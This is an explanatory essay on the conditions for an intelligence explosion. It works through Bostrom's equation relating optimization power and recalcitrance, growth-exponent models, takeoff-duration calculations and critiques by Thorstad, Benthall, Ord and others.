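# Conditions for an intelligence explosion: sustained high optimization power and low recalcitrance

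## Bostrom's equation and what its terms mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which machine intelligence rises quickly from roughly the human level to far above it, because machines have taken over most of the work of improving machines. Whether one could happen depends on how much effort goes into making a system more intelligent and how hard the system is to improve. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the effort "optimization power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance", and related them in a short equation. Several later critics have kept his terms but rejected his conclusion.

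The idea of an intelligence explosion is half a century older than Bostrom's equation. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out how the process is meant to repeat. The first system creates a second, which creates a third, and each is better than the last at AI research.

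Good did not say how fast the machines would improve. Each machine might improve on its predecessor only slightly, take decades to do so, or find less to improve than the one before. He did think it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, but he gave no derivation. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the problem quantitatively, asking whether a system can get "sustained returns" when it reinvests its cognitive improvements in further improvement.

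### The takeoff and its landmarks

Bostrom asks how long it would take to get from a machine of human-level general ability to one that is radically superintelligent (p. 62). He separates this from the question of when the human-level machine will arrive. Someone could expect that machine to be a century away and still think that getting from there to superintelligence would take a week.

Bostrom defines the stages of a takeoff by fixed levels of ability (pp. 62–63). The human baseline is the effective intellectual ability of a representative adult who has the information sources and technological aids of a developed country. The takeoff begins when a machine reaches this baseline. The civilization baseline is the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. Bostrom fixes both baselines at their levels in about 2014, so that they stay the same even if people later become more capable. The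 takeoff ends at strong superintelligence, a level vastly above humanity's combined ability. A machine that outperformed every individual scientist might still be well short of that level.

As an AI system improves, it may pass the crossover, the point beyond which its further improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from others' work on it. Bostrom adds in an endnote that the crossover may be an interval rather than a sharp point, with the system outdoing the outside research team on more and more of the relevant tasks.

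A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days (pp. 63–64). These boundaries are loose, and Bostrom later counts weeks as fast too (p. 78). He sorts takeoffs by length because length determines how people could respond. Decades would leave time to train experts and negotiate treaties. Over months or years, governments could use existing institutions but could hardly build new ones. In a takeoff of hours, nearly everything would depend on preparations already made. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, though he does not exclude a slow one (p. 77).

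### The equation

To estimate the speed, Bostrom writes (p. 65):

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

or, in symbols, dI/dt = O/R, where I is the system's intelligence and t is time.

Optimization power (O) is the design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, weighted by quality, so an hour from a brilliant engineer counts for more than an hour from a mediocre one. Recalcitrance (R) is the inverse of the system's responsiveness to that effort. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* defines it more exactly as the amount of optimization power needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit from its current level.

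Suppose we could measure intelligence in points and effort in researcher-years. If each of the next few points took 50 researcher-years, a team of 100 people would raise the system's intelligence by two points a year. If each point after that required 100 researcher-years, the same team would add one point a year, and the project would need 200 people to keep up its old pace.

Recalcitrance can go up or down as the system improves. Bostrom compares it to a jigsaw puzzle (p. 66). The corners and edges go in easily, the middle is slow, and near the end the work speeds up again because so few pieces and gaps remain. Researchers usually make the easiest improvements first, which raises recalcitrance, but some improvements make later ones easier. On p. 66 and again on p. 73, Bostrom raises the possibility that recalcitrance increases with intelligence. Benthall (2017) misreads him in *Don't Fear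 the Reaper*, objecting that Bostrom does not mention this possibility.

### Who supplies the effort

Optimization power can come from the system itself, from the project that runs it, or from the rest of the world. Bostrom simply adds the three (p. 75):

O = O_system + O_project + O_world

The world's term covers only work that helps the system, such as a university's published algorithm or a chipmaker's faster processor. It is close to zero for a completely isolated project, even though the project started with computers, concepts and trained staff from the wider economy. The project's own term is usually a small share of the world's research capability, with rare exceptions like the Manhattan Project, which drew a large fraction of the best physicists to Los Alamos. The system's term starts small because an early AI is not very good at AI design. Only that skill counts toward the term,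 so a system could be superb at law or chess and add nothing to O.

The crossover occurs when O_system > O_project + O_world. It matters because it changes how much total effort rises when the system improves. If the system supplies 10 of 100 units of effort and outsiders supply the rest, doubling the system's contribution raises the total by only 10 percent, but if the system supplies 90, the same doubling raises the total by 90 percent. Before the crossover, effort grows mostly because people decide to put more in, which Bostrom expects them to do once a project looks promising. After it, effort grows roughly in line with the system's own ability.

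Many technologies contribute to their own improvement without coming close to this point. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on the book, uses Google as an example. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, its own staff benefit, but the feedback loop is negligible because they spend perhaps 0.5 percent of their working hours on searches. The company therefore saves 0.05 percent of its working time and makes its next improvements 1.0005 times as fast. To reach the crossover, Google's products would have to provide most of what its employees need to work. The post also suggests a cleaner definition of the crossover, as the point where a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs.

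### Where the paired condition comes from

In Thorstad's summary, Bostrom holds that an intelligence explosion will result if a high amount of optimization power acts throughout a "sustained period of low recalcitrance". Thorstad is a philosopher who thinks the growth assumptions behind the explosion lack support.

Bostrom makes a looser claim, writing that a fast takeoff "does not require" low recalcitrance during the transition (p. 73). Recalcitrance could stay constant, or even rise moderately, if optimization power grew quickly enough. For example, if the system becomes twice as hard to improve while the effort quadruples, intelligence rises twice as fast as before. High O with low R is therefore sufficient but not necessary for rapid growth. An explosion requires the ratio of O to R to stay high.

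Evidence that AI research gets harder as it advances does not rule out an explosion, because the effort may grow faster than the difficulty. Benthall gives a simple case in which effort does not outpace difficulty. The system's contribution to O rises in proportion to its intelligence, outside effort stays constant, and recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence. In the long run the two increases cancel, so there is no explosion: the system keeps working on itself but gains about the same amount of intelligence each year.

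The defender must also show that low recalcitrance is sustained. Low recalcitrance at the human baseline would start a takeoff, but strong superintelligence is far above that baseline. Bostrom comes closest to addressing this when he supposes, as part of an illustration, that recalcitrance might fall around the human baseline and stay low past the crossover for "some distance beyond", perhaps until the system nears fundamental physical limits (p. 76). *Superintelligence 6* lays out the chapter's argument step by step and cites pages of the book for the claims that recalcitrance will hold steady or drop at human level and that effort will increase. It cites none for the claim that recalcitrance will not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence, and the conclusion doesn't follow without that claim.

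### The charge of circularity

A more basic objection is that the equation has no content. *What is optimization power, formally?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, follows up the index entries for the term in *Superintelligence* and finds it defined only in terms of recalcitrance and the rate of change, which the post calls "an empty definition". This is a little unfair, since "quality-weighted design effort" is a definition of sorts, but it has no unit and no method for weighing quality. The problem is worse for recalcitrance. Bostrom notes that anyone who knew the design effort and the resulting rate of improvement could calculate it (p. 66). If there is no other way to find it, the equation will hold whatever happens, because any slowdown under constant effort counts by definition as a rise in recalcitrance.

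The equation would then be an accounting identity, like the statement that a country's output equals its number of workers times the output per worker. Such identities are true but can't predict anything by themselves. It is also unclear whether some factors belong under optimization power or recalcitrance. Twice as many researchers often make less than twice the progress, partly because they duplicate one another's work, and Bostrom's definitions don't settle whether this is a loss of quality-weighted effort or a rise in recalcitrance. Computing power is similarly ambiguous. He treats extra hardware as an easy way to make the system itself more capable, hence as a source of low recalcitrance (pp. 72–73), but a page later he lists it among the inputs that a project might buy to speed up its research, hence as optimization power.

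The shape of the recalcitrance curve also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Yudkowsky cites chess programs, where exponentially more computing power yields only linear gains in how many moves ahead the program searches, and apparently in its Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength). Each doubling of hardware doubles a program's ability if ability is measured in positions searched per second, but adds only a fixed number of points if it is measured in Elo. For the same machine and the same effort, recalcitrance is therefore constant on the first scale and climbs steeply on the second.

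Bostrom concedes that the expression is "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify intelligence, design effort and recalcitrance (p. 65). Benthall also regrets the missing units but still finds the model useful for making intuitions explicit. Yudkowsky is less concerned about definitions. He argues that early scientists could ask why fire is hot by pointing at a burning heap of sticks, and would have gone wrong only by building a theory of fire into the question. His earlier work defines optimization power differently from Bostrom, as the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, steered games towards winning positions. But he warns that this definition may not suit the present problem, because it corresponds poorly to anything in the historical record, and he recommends reasoning about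 observable quantities.

That advice points to the best answer to the circularity charge. An identity with three terms becomes useful once two of them are measured independently, because the third can then be calculated and claims about how it will change as the system improves can be tested. Bostrom makes a start in an endnote on Moore's law. In one version of the law, computing power per dollar doubles about every 18 months. The semiconductor industry achieved this with growing investment and a growing workforce, so improvement per unit of input was slower. Bostrom thinks that 18 months may be a plausible doubling time per unit of input once advances in software are included, a rough estimate that could be checked.

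Later researchers have replaced intelligence with efficiency, measured by how much computing power an AI system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Halving that requirement doubles efficiency. Ord describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues that uses this measure, starting from AI that can do research as well as a person. The total amount of AI labour is the available computing power multiplied by the AI's efficiency, so doubling efficiency lets the same data centre do twice as much research. Efficiency replaces Bostrom's I, and labour replaces his O. The model represents rising recalcitrance with a term that economists already use for the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec took the same approach decades earlier.

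Ord points out that a model that makes this substitution describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely an explosion of labour, in which the number of artificial researchers soars while each stays about as able as before. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the systems could also put effort into becoming more intelligent and would presumably do some of both. A large enough population of human-level systems might still reach Bostrom's civilization baseline by numbers alone, because that baseline measures combined ability. Strong superintelligence lies vastly beyond it, and according to Ord there is still no model of how intelligence itself would grow.

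## What "sustained" requires of the growth curve

Bostrom's equation gives the speed of improvement at a single moment. The length of a takeoff depends on the speed at every level between the human baseline and strong superintelligence, and a system that improves quickly at the early levels may improve slowly at later ones.

To find the length, turn the equation upside down. If intelligence rises at the rate O/R, each further unit of intelligence takes a time of R/O. The time needed to climb from a starting level I₀ to a higher level I₁ is the sum of R/O over all the levels between them:

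T = ∫ (R/O) dI, from I₀ to I₁

Ord uses the same sum to work out when a growing system passes any given height.

The total time is the sum of the times for each level, so easy levels do little to make up for a hard one. Suppose a system has to climb ten levels, and nine of them take a month each while the tenth takes ten years. The whole climb takes ten years and nine months. If someone made the nine easy levels instant, it would still take ten years. Most of the levels are quick, so a researcher who sampled a few at random would probably conclude that the whole climb was quick too.

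The sum also avoids part of the measurement problem. Recalcitrance depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, and so does whether intelligence grows exponentially. The time engineers took to get from one particular machine to another is the same on every scale, so a claim that the takeoff will last two years means the same thing whichever scale is used.

### The growth exponent

Theorists often simplify the sum by supposing that effort and difficulty are both powers of intelligence. Let O be proportional to I^a and R to I^b. If a is 1, a system twice as intelligent supplies twice the effort. If b is 1, a system twice as intelligent is twice as hard to improve by one more unit. A b of zero means constant recalcitrance, and a negative b means that improvement gets easier. Dividing O by R gives

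dI/dt = k × I^g, where g = a − b

and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent g depends only on the difference between a and b, so a system whose effort grows with the square of its intelligence while its difficulty grows in proportion follows the same curve as one with proportional effort and constant difficulty.

The exponent determines how each doubling compares with the last. Every time I doubles, the length of the next doubling is multiplied by 2^(1−g).

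When g is 1, all doublings take equally long and growth is exponential. When g is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and growth is hyperbolic. Ord describes an early example by Ray Solomonoff, with g equal to 2, in which digital researchers work on making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers, so if one doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three. These times add up to four years, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings in four years.

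When g is between 0 and 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, although the number of units gained per month still rises. If g is 0.5, for instance, intelligence grows roughly with the square of time. When g is 0, the system gains the same number of units every month, so growth is linear and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. When g is below 0, the monthly gain shrinks.

The differences grow with the range. The table below gives times in months for systems that all start at level 1 and initially improve by one unit a month.

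| Growth exponent g | From 1 to 10 | From 10 to 100 | From 100 to 1,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 13.7 | 43.2 | 61.2 |
| 0 | 9 | 90 | 900 | 999 |

Ben Hoffman's essay *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* sets out the same regimes but assumes that all the effort comes from the system and equals its intelligence. That fixes a at 1, so recalcitrance alone determines the outcome. Falling recalcitrance gives a singularity, constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, and rising recalcitrance gives slower growth. These results don't hold if a differs from 1. For example, if a system had to become four times as intelligent to supply twice the useful effort, even constant recalcitrance would produce growth slower than exponential.

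Growth also need not follow a power law. In one of Ord's examples, the level of ability, A, grows at a rate proportional to A log A. This outpaces every exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord warns that monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 percent would fit such a curve, so rising percentages alone don't show that growth is hyperbolic.

A more serious limitation for judging whether rapid improvement would last is that a power law assumes the same exponent at every level, which nothing guarantees. In Bostrom's jigsaw puzzle, the difficulty rises and then falls, so no single value of b could describe it. Projecting one value of g across the whole range already assumes that the conditions are sustained.

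### Two scenarios from Superintelligence

Bostrom works through two scenarios in a box on the mathematics of the takeoff (pp. 75–77). In one, recalcitrance is constant, and the AI supplies all the optimization power and uses all its intelligence to improve itself. O then equals I, and the equation becomes dI/dt = I/R. The solution is I = A × e^(t/R), where A is the starting level. Growth is exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.69 times R. If R is one month, the system doubles every three weeks, and if R is ten years, it doubles about every seven years. Bostrom thinks the doubling time could be as short as seconds in some scenarios (p. 74), but that would depend on the value of R, because exponential growth can happen at any pace.

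In the other scenario, recalcitrance falls. Before the AI can contribute much, people supply a constant effort, c, and the system's capacity, I, doubles every 18 months. Each doubling adds twice as much capacity as the last for the same work, which implies that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Growth in this early period is therefore dI/dt = c × I, and an 18-month doubling time makes c equal to (ln 2)/18, or about 0.0385 per month.

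Bostrom then adds the AI's own effort, which he again sets equal to I, and lets recalcitrance go on falling in the same way:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I

The crossover comes when the AI's effort matches everyone else's, at I = c. From there we can find the time to any higher level. Let x be the system's intelligence as a multiple of its crossover level, so that x = I/c. The equation becomes dx/dt = c × x(1 + x), and adding up the time from 1 to x gives

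t = (1/c) × ln(2x/(1 + x))

Setting x to 2 gives 7.5 months for the next doubling, which is Bostrom's figure. A tenfold gain takes 15.5 months and a hundredfold gain 17.7. As x grows, the fraction 2x/(1 + x) approaches 2, so t approaches ln 2/c, which is 18 months. In the formula, x therefore becomes infinite exactly one old doubling time after the crossover.

Bostrom puts the thousandfold gain "within 17.9 months", and Thorstad repeats the figure. The formula gives 17.97 months. At 17.9 months the system has grown only about 260-fold. The error doesn't affect the argument, because the system grows by the remaining factor of nearly four in little more than two days. But it does show how much of hyperbolic growth happens at the very end. The first doubling takes over 40 percent of the 18 months, while the climb from a thousandfold to a millionfold takes about 19 hours.

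This speed depends on both the AI's help, which increases total effort, and the continuing fall in recalcitrance, which makes each unit of effort count for more. With both, a thousandfold gain in capacity takes 18 months. If the AI contributes nothing but recalcitrance keeps falling, and the rest of Bostrom's numbers stay the same, capacity keeps doubling every 18 months and the same gain takes about 15 years. If the AI contributes fully but recalcitrance stays at its crossover value, the gain takes about 13 and a half years.

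So the scenario depends heavily on recalcitrance falling by a factor of a thousand after the crossover, in step with the thousandfold rise in intelligence. Bostrom offers no evidence that it would fall so far. He presents the two scenarios as illustrations and claims only that the feedback loop around the crossover tends strongly to make the takeoff faster than it would otherwise be (p. 77). He also accepts that the falling-recalcitrance scenario must break down as the system nears the physical limits of computing. (He writes that recalcitrance would then stop being "constant", evidently another slip.) Hoffman considers the case for falling recalcitrance ambiguous even in the computer industry, whose progress Bostrom used as a model, because the industry kept adding resources.

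### When difficulty keeps pace with intelligence

Benthall's model, in which recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, has this equation:

dI/dt = (α_o I + β_o) / (α_r I + β_r)

In the numerator, β_o is the effort outsiders supply and α_o is the effort the system adds per unit of its intelligence. In the denominator, β_r is the initial recalcitrance and α_r is how much it rises per unit of intelligence. As intelligence becomes very large, the rate of growth approaches α_o/α_r and the growth exponent is 0, which is why Benthall expects no explosion.

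Eventual linear growth is not enough to establish that conclusion. While α_r I is still small compared with β_r, recalcitrance is nearly constant and growth is nearly exponential. How long this lasts depends on how steeply difficulty rises. If we ignore outside effort, which would only speed up growth, and set α_o to 1, β_r to one month and the starting level to 1, a thousandfold gain takes about 84 years when each unit of intelligence adds a full month to recalcitrance. It takes about 17 months when each unit adds a hundredth of a month. Both systems end up growing linearly, but the second settles at nearly 100 units a month and completes the thousandfold gain before the limit to linear growth holds it back much.

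Benthall treats exponential growth as the mark of an explosion, and neither system meets that standard. Bostrom instead classifies takeoffs by how long they last. If a thousandfold gain were enough to reach strong superintelligence, the 17-month case would be one of his moderate takeoffs. In the long run, each doubling takes such a system twice as long as the one before, but Benthall's model doesn't specify whether this slowdown comes before or after the system has become vastly superhuman.

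### Four takeoffs with the same beginning

This example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A system starts at intelligence level 1 and supplies all the effort that goes into improving it, so O equals I. Recalcitrance stays at one month until the system is ten times as intelligent, then rises as (I/10)^b. The table gives times in months for four values of b.

| Value of b after the first tenfold gain | Growth exponent after it | From 1 to 10 | From 10 to 100 | From 100 to 1,000 | Total |
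|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 13.7 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.3 | 9 | 90 | 101 |
| 2 | −1 | 2.3 | 49.5 | 4,950 | 5,002 |

The system becomes a thousand times as intelligent in seven months if recalcitrance stays flat, and in a little over four centuries if b is 2. The four cases are identical for the first 2.3 months. During that time, engineers who measured the system daily would see it double every three weeks, with no sign of growing difficulty, and could not tell which row of the table applied.

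An overhang is a stock of something that a new system could exploit quickly, such as spare computing power or the text of the internet. It lowers recalcitrance only until the system has used it up, so it saves only the time that the gains it covers would otherwise have taken. Suppose an overhang carried the system through its first tenfold gain instantly. Every total in the table would fall by 2.3 months. The system would still have the same ability at level 10 and face the same difficulty from there on, so the slowest takeoff would still last more than four centuries. An overhang could produce an explosion by itself only if it covered most of the distance to superintelligence.

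The row with b at 0.5 supports the other side. After its first tenfold gain, this system has a growth exponent of 0.5, well below the threshold for acceleration, so each doubling takes longer than the last. It still becomes a thousand times as intelligent in 20 months. Any finite gain takes a finite time, provided that the effort never drops to zero and the difficulty never becomes infinite. A critic who shows that g is below 1 has therefore ruled out runaway growth, but not a large increase in intelligence.

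### What one stretch can show about the rest

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, holds computing power and human labour fixed and asks whether the percentage growth rate of AI technology rises as the technology improves. The growth rate is rising at a given level of technology if the growth exponent there is above 1. Tadepalli's definition of an intelligence explosion requires a sustained rise, meaning that the exponent stays above 1 by some margin however advanced the technology becomes. This rules out a temporary rise in the growth rate, or a rise that levels off into steady exponential growth.

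This definition separates a lasting acceleration from a spurt by what happens as the technology level goes to infinity, but a takeoff has to cover only a finite distance. Suppose recalcitrance in the example above stayed at one month until the system was a billion times as intelligent, and then rose steeply. The system would fail Tadepalli's test even though it had made its billionfold gain in 21 months. Another system could pass the test but first have to get through a stretch that takes 300 years. No real technology could pass the test if it is read literally. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) acknowledges that the returns to AI research must eventually drop below the level needed for acceleration, because progress will run into computational and physical limits. How much progress can come before those limits is uncertain, and it matters more for a takeoff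 than the behaviour at infinity.

Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the form of the curve, measurements at the current level can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way, because faster growth at some levels can make up for slower growth at others. He would count a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and recommends also tracking how the exponent is changing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model that includes delays in the feedback. In this model, strong enough feedback makes small advances grow larger as they pass around the loop, but this does not imply that capability will grow indefinitely. Fast progress is also not a reliable sign of strong feedback, since ordinary research can drive progress in the model without any feedback.

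Thorstad makes this complaint about the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of the kind. Thorstad replies that the comparison covers only one point on the curve, a very early one, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that returns were high in Turing's day and still expect them to fall.

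Population growth is the standard warning that acceleration may not last. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to the history of world population and found that it reached infinity in 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical paper on the timing of an intelligence explosion, notes that the date is now a month away and the population is still finite. Thorstad reports that population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but that a 2019 United Nations projection has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. On that projection, a period of sharp acceleration will have ended with a fairly modest total.

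The same history also gives some support to hyperbolic models. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) cites another demographic model, by Sergei Kapitza, as a case in which a formula that runs to infinity described growth precisely over a limited interval. Ord adds that a short interval can still cover a very large gain, because so much of hyperbolic growth happens in its last moments. If an AI's growth stopped following the hyperbola only after a thousandfold or millionfold gain, the formula would still have been right about nearly everything that mattered. Population left its curve after a gain of less than sevenfold since 1900. This shows that hyperbolic growth ends, but not how large a gain an AI would make before it did.

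Ord sketches one path on which the exponent changes. At first people do all the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate climbs, so the exponent is above 1 for a time. Once the rounds reach some minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster pace, until the system approaches a ceiling and levels off. Anyone who measured the exponent in the middle of this process would correctly find acceleration, but would be wrong to project it forward to a date at which ability becomes infinite.

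### Shape, speed and range

Much of the disagreement about what counts as an explosion comes from confusing three properties of the curve. Its shape, which g describes, is how the percentage growth rate changes as the system improves. Its speed is how long the first doubling takes. Its range is how much the system has to improve.

Current definitions refer to different properties of the growth curve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for the case in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which depends only on the curve's shape. Under this definition, a system that doubled every second forever would not be exploding, because its growth would be only exponential. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* quotes a definition by Chan and colleagues based on speed, in which AI drives its own progress so fast that years of advances happen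 within months. Bostrom's concept of a takeoff concerns how long AI takes to cross a fixed range of capability.

The shape of a growth curve doesn't determine its speed, and even exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, the same gain would take 20 years, though both curves have a growth exponent of exactly 1. Thorstad also points out that "accelerating growth" is ambiguous. An exponential curve gains more units each year, so it accelerates in absolute terms, but its percentage growth rate stays constant.

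Hyperbolic growth can also be slow. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size. This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of about 2, yet for nearly all of that time a person would have noticed no growth. Growth can speed up without changing the shape of its curve. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, with many of the dangers of an explosion.

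Whether the curve reaches infinity gets more attention than it warrants. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects an infinite quantity in reality, and according to *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Chan and colleagues treat the infinity in their model as the point where the model breaks down. Some measures could become infinite harmlessly. One of Ord's examples is the average time a system works before making a mistake. If the system became perfectly reliable at a certain kind of task, this measure would go to infinity, while the share of tasks it got right would reach 100 percent.

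Over a limited range, curves on either side of the threshold are hard to tell apart. Suppose systems start at level 1 and initially improve by one unit a month, as in the earlier table. With an exponent of 1.01, the curve reaches infinity in a finite time, and a thousandfold gain takes 6.7 months. With an exponent of 0.99, the same gain takes 7.2 months, but the curve never reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord stresses that the long-run behaviour of these models is extremely sensitive to small differences near the threshold, and that measurements of intelligence are too rough to detect them. An error of that size in the exponent would hardly change an estimate of how long a takeoff would last.

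How much the required range of growth matters depends on the shape of the growth curve. Thorstad quotes Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who ask for a machine at least a hundred to a thousand times above the human level, and Chalmers, who considers one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. It isn't obvious how to turn Chalmers's comparison into a number. If growth is hyperbolic, the choice of target hardly matters, since Bostrom's falling-recalcitrance scenario reaches any of them within 18 months of the crossover. If growth is exponential, each further tenfold gain adds the same amount of time. If the exponent b is below 1, the choice of target can determine whether the growth counts as an intelligence explosion. In the invented example with b at 0.5, the system becomes a hundred times as intelligent in under seven months and a thousand times in 20 months,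 but takes almost 53 years to become a million times as intelligent.

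## The case that the conditions will hold

Recalcitrance could fall at about the point where a machine matches a person, because the obstacles that delay the first human-level machine may differ from those that stand in the way of improving it. Bostrom calls it "a very unsafe assumption" (p. 68) that raising an already very capable machine from human-level to superhuman intelligence will be harder than getting it to the human level. Some of his reasons involve a single gain, which could start a takeoff but not keep it going, while others involve a source of improvement that might last.

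He expects this only of machines, because he thinks other ways of raising intelligence are slow (pp. 66–67). Outside the poorest countries, better diets have already produced most of the gains they can. Genetic selection could do more, but each generation would have to grow up before it contributed. All efforts to improve organisations raise humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year.

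### Why recalcitrance might fall near the human level

Suppose programmers have everything they need for human-level AI except one idea, which takes them decades to find. When they find it, the AI might jump from below the human level to far above it (p. 69). This one-time gain could make up most of a takeoff if the rest of the technology had already improved well beyond what a human-level system requires. But finding one insight late doesn't make the next one easier to find.

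A similar jump could come from an AI with two parts that solve problems in different ways (pp. 69–70). One part uses techniques for particular subjects, and the other can reason about anything. The system gives whichever answer is better. If the specialised part performs at a level of 50, and engineers raise the general part by 10 points a year from 10, the whole system stays at 50 for four years and looks almost impossible to improve. After that it gains 10 points a year, although the engineers work no harder. Recalcitrance falls only once, but the faster pace lasts for as long as the general part keeps improving at its old rate. The example gives no reason to think that rate would hold far above the human level.

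Bostrom takes another point from Yudkowsky, that a "village idiot" and Einstein are almost in the same place on a scale of intelligence that includes mice and chimpanzees, though people tend to think of them as opposite extremes (p. 70). An AI could improve slowly for years while observers kept calling it dumb, then go from below the dullest person to above the cleverest in about a month. Bostrom concludes that building a machine as clever as the village idiot will almost certainly take longer than making that machine much cleverer than any human.

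This argument corrects an illusion that makes progress below the human level look slower than it is, and it gives some reason to think the human level is not a natural stopping point. It doesn't identify any new source of improvement, either one-time or continuing. It also covers only a small part of the takeoff, because it reaches only as far as Einstein, and strong superintelligence is far above the combined ability of all humanity.

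A system can also become more capable by learning more, without any change to its basic design. Bostrom imagines an AI that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at the speed of TextRunner, a research program that processed 500 million web pages (pp. 70–71). At first its ignorance offsets its speed and memory, so overall it solves problems about as well as a person. Within a few weeks it has mastered everything in the Library of Congress and become at least weakly superintelligent.

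An AI can gain from reading a library only once, because nobody learns much from reading the same books twice. As Bostrom acknowledges, the gain also depends on the AI reaching human level before it has absorbed this material, and today's developers trained their models on much of it before they reached that level. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI progress has relied heavily on internet data, and after 2028 the supply will probably grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Much of this overhang has therefore already been used up. In mathematics and programming, models now learn by attempting problems and finding out whether they succeeded, which could remain a source of improvement for longer. This works well where a computer can check the answer quickly, but in biology the feedback might have to come from slower and more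 expensive experiments.

The hardware overhang is the easiest to quantify. Anyone with a human-level program could run more copies of it, or run it faster, by adding computers. If the program ran on an ordinary PC, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much hardware (p. 72), and custom chips might multiply performance by another ten to a hundred (p. 73). A thousandfold increase in hardware and a hundredfold gain from custom chips would together allow 100,000 copies to run instead of one.

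These gains also come only once, and the price of computing would rise as digital minds took up more of the world's computers. New factories and better chips would keep adding to the supply, but this would take years. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a paper on the AI Alignment Forum, treats chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops alongside software. If AI sped up either one, hardware would become a continuing source of growth.

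Bostrom thinks a stock of unused algorithms is less likely. In an endnote, he gives neural networks as a possible example, since researchers shelved them because they needed too much computing power and returned to them once graphics processors made them practical to run.

His remaining case is whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail and run a working model of it on a computer. The first emulation would require enormous advances in scanning and interpreting the images, but improving it would be mostly a software problem (p. 68). Programmers could add neurons to one region to see whether performance improved, or find simpler models of a neuron that did the same job. They could scan people with other talents, and managers could learn how to organise workers they can copy and reset.

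Each of these improvements would eventually run out. Bostrom expects recalcitrance to fall sharply when emulation becomes possible, but says it may rise again once programmers have removed the worst inefficiencies and further scans add little (p. 69). Scanning a single brain might be enough, because each copy could train in a different field. Politics could raise or lower recalcitrance, because emulations or their supporters might win limits on copying, or competition might remove such limits.

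Most of these reasons describe gains that a system could make only once. The reasons are stronger together, because a system needs only one easy way to improve. Even if its algorithms were very hard to improve, its overall recalcitrance could still be low while it had books left to read or computers to buy (p. 70). A few large gains might also carry a system from the human baseline past the crossover.

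### Why effort might rise

Bostrom divides the growth of optimization power into two phases, before and after the crossover (p. 74). Before the crossover, researchers work harder on a promising system, the project hires more of them, and investors pay for more computing power. Optimization power would rise most steeply if human-level AI took the world by surprise, because research everywhere could suddenly focus on a small project, though some of the newcomers would join its competitors. In an endnote, Bostrom adds the condition that people don't already know recalcitrance is so high that investment would be futile.

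This phase can't last indefinitely, because researchers and money are limited. It has also started early. AI companies are already investing more, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. That leaves less room for the sudden rush Bostrom imagined.

After the crossover, the effort grows with the system, so this part of Bostrom's case best fits the requirement for a sustained process. This growth is also why he thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is possible even if recalcitrance is not low.

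He cautions, however, that the shape of the recalcitrance curve in this region is "not yet well characterized", and that it is unclear how hard it would be to improve a human-level system's software or expand its hardware (p. 77). The first such system might come from a large project that already used expensive supercomputers. Giving it a thousand times more computing power would then be expensive, and Moore's law might have run out as well. For these reasons he doesn't exclude a slow takeoff. Given how much AI companies now spend, the expensive project seems to describe the present much better than the program on a PC does.

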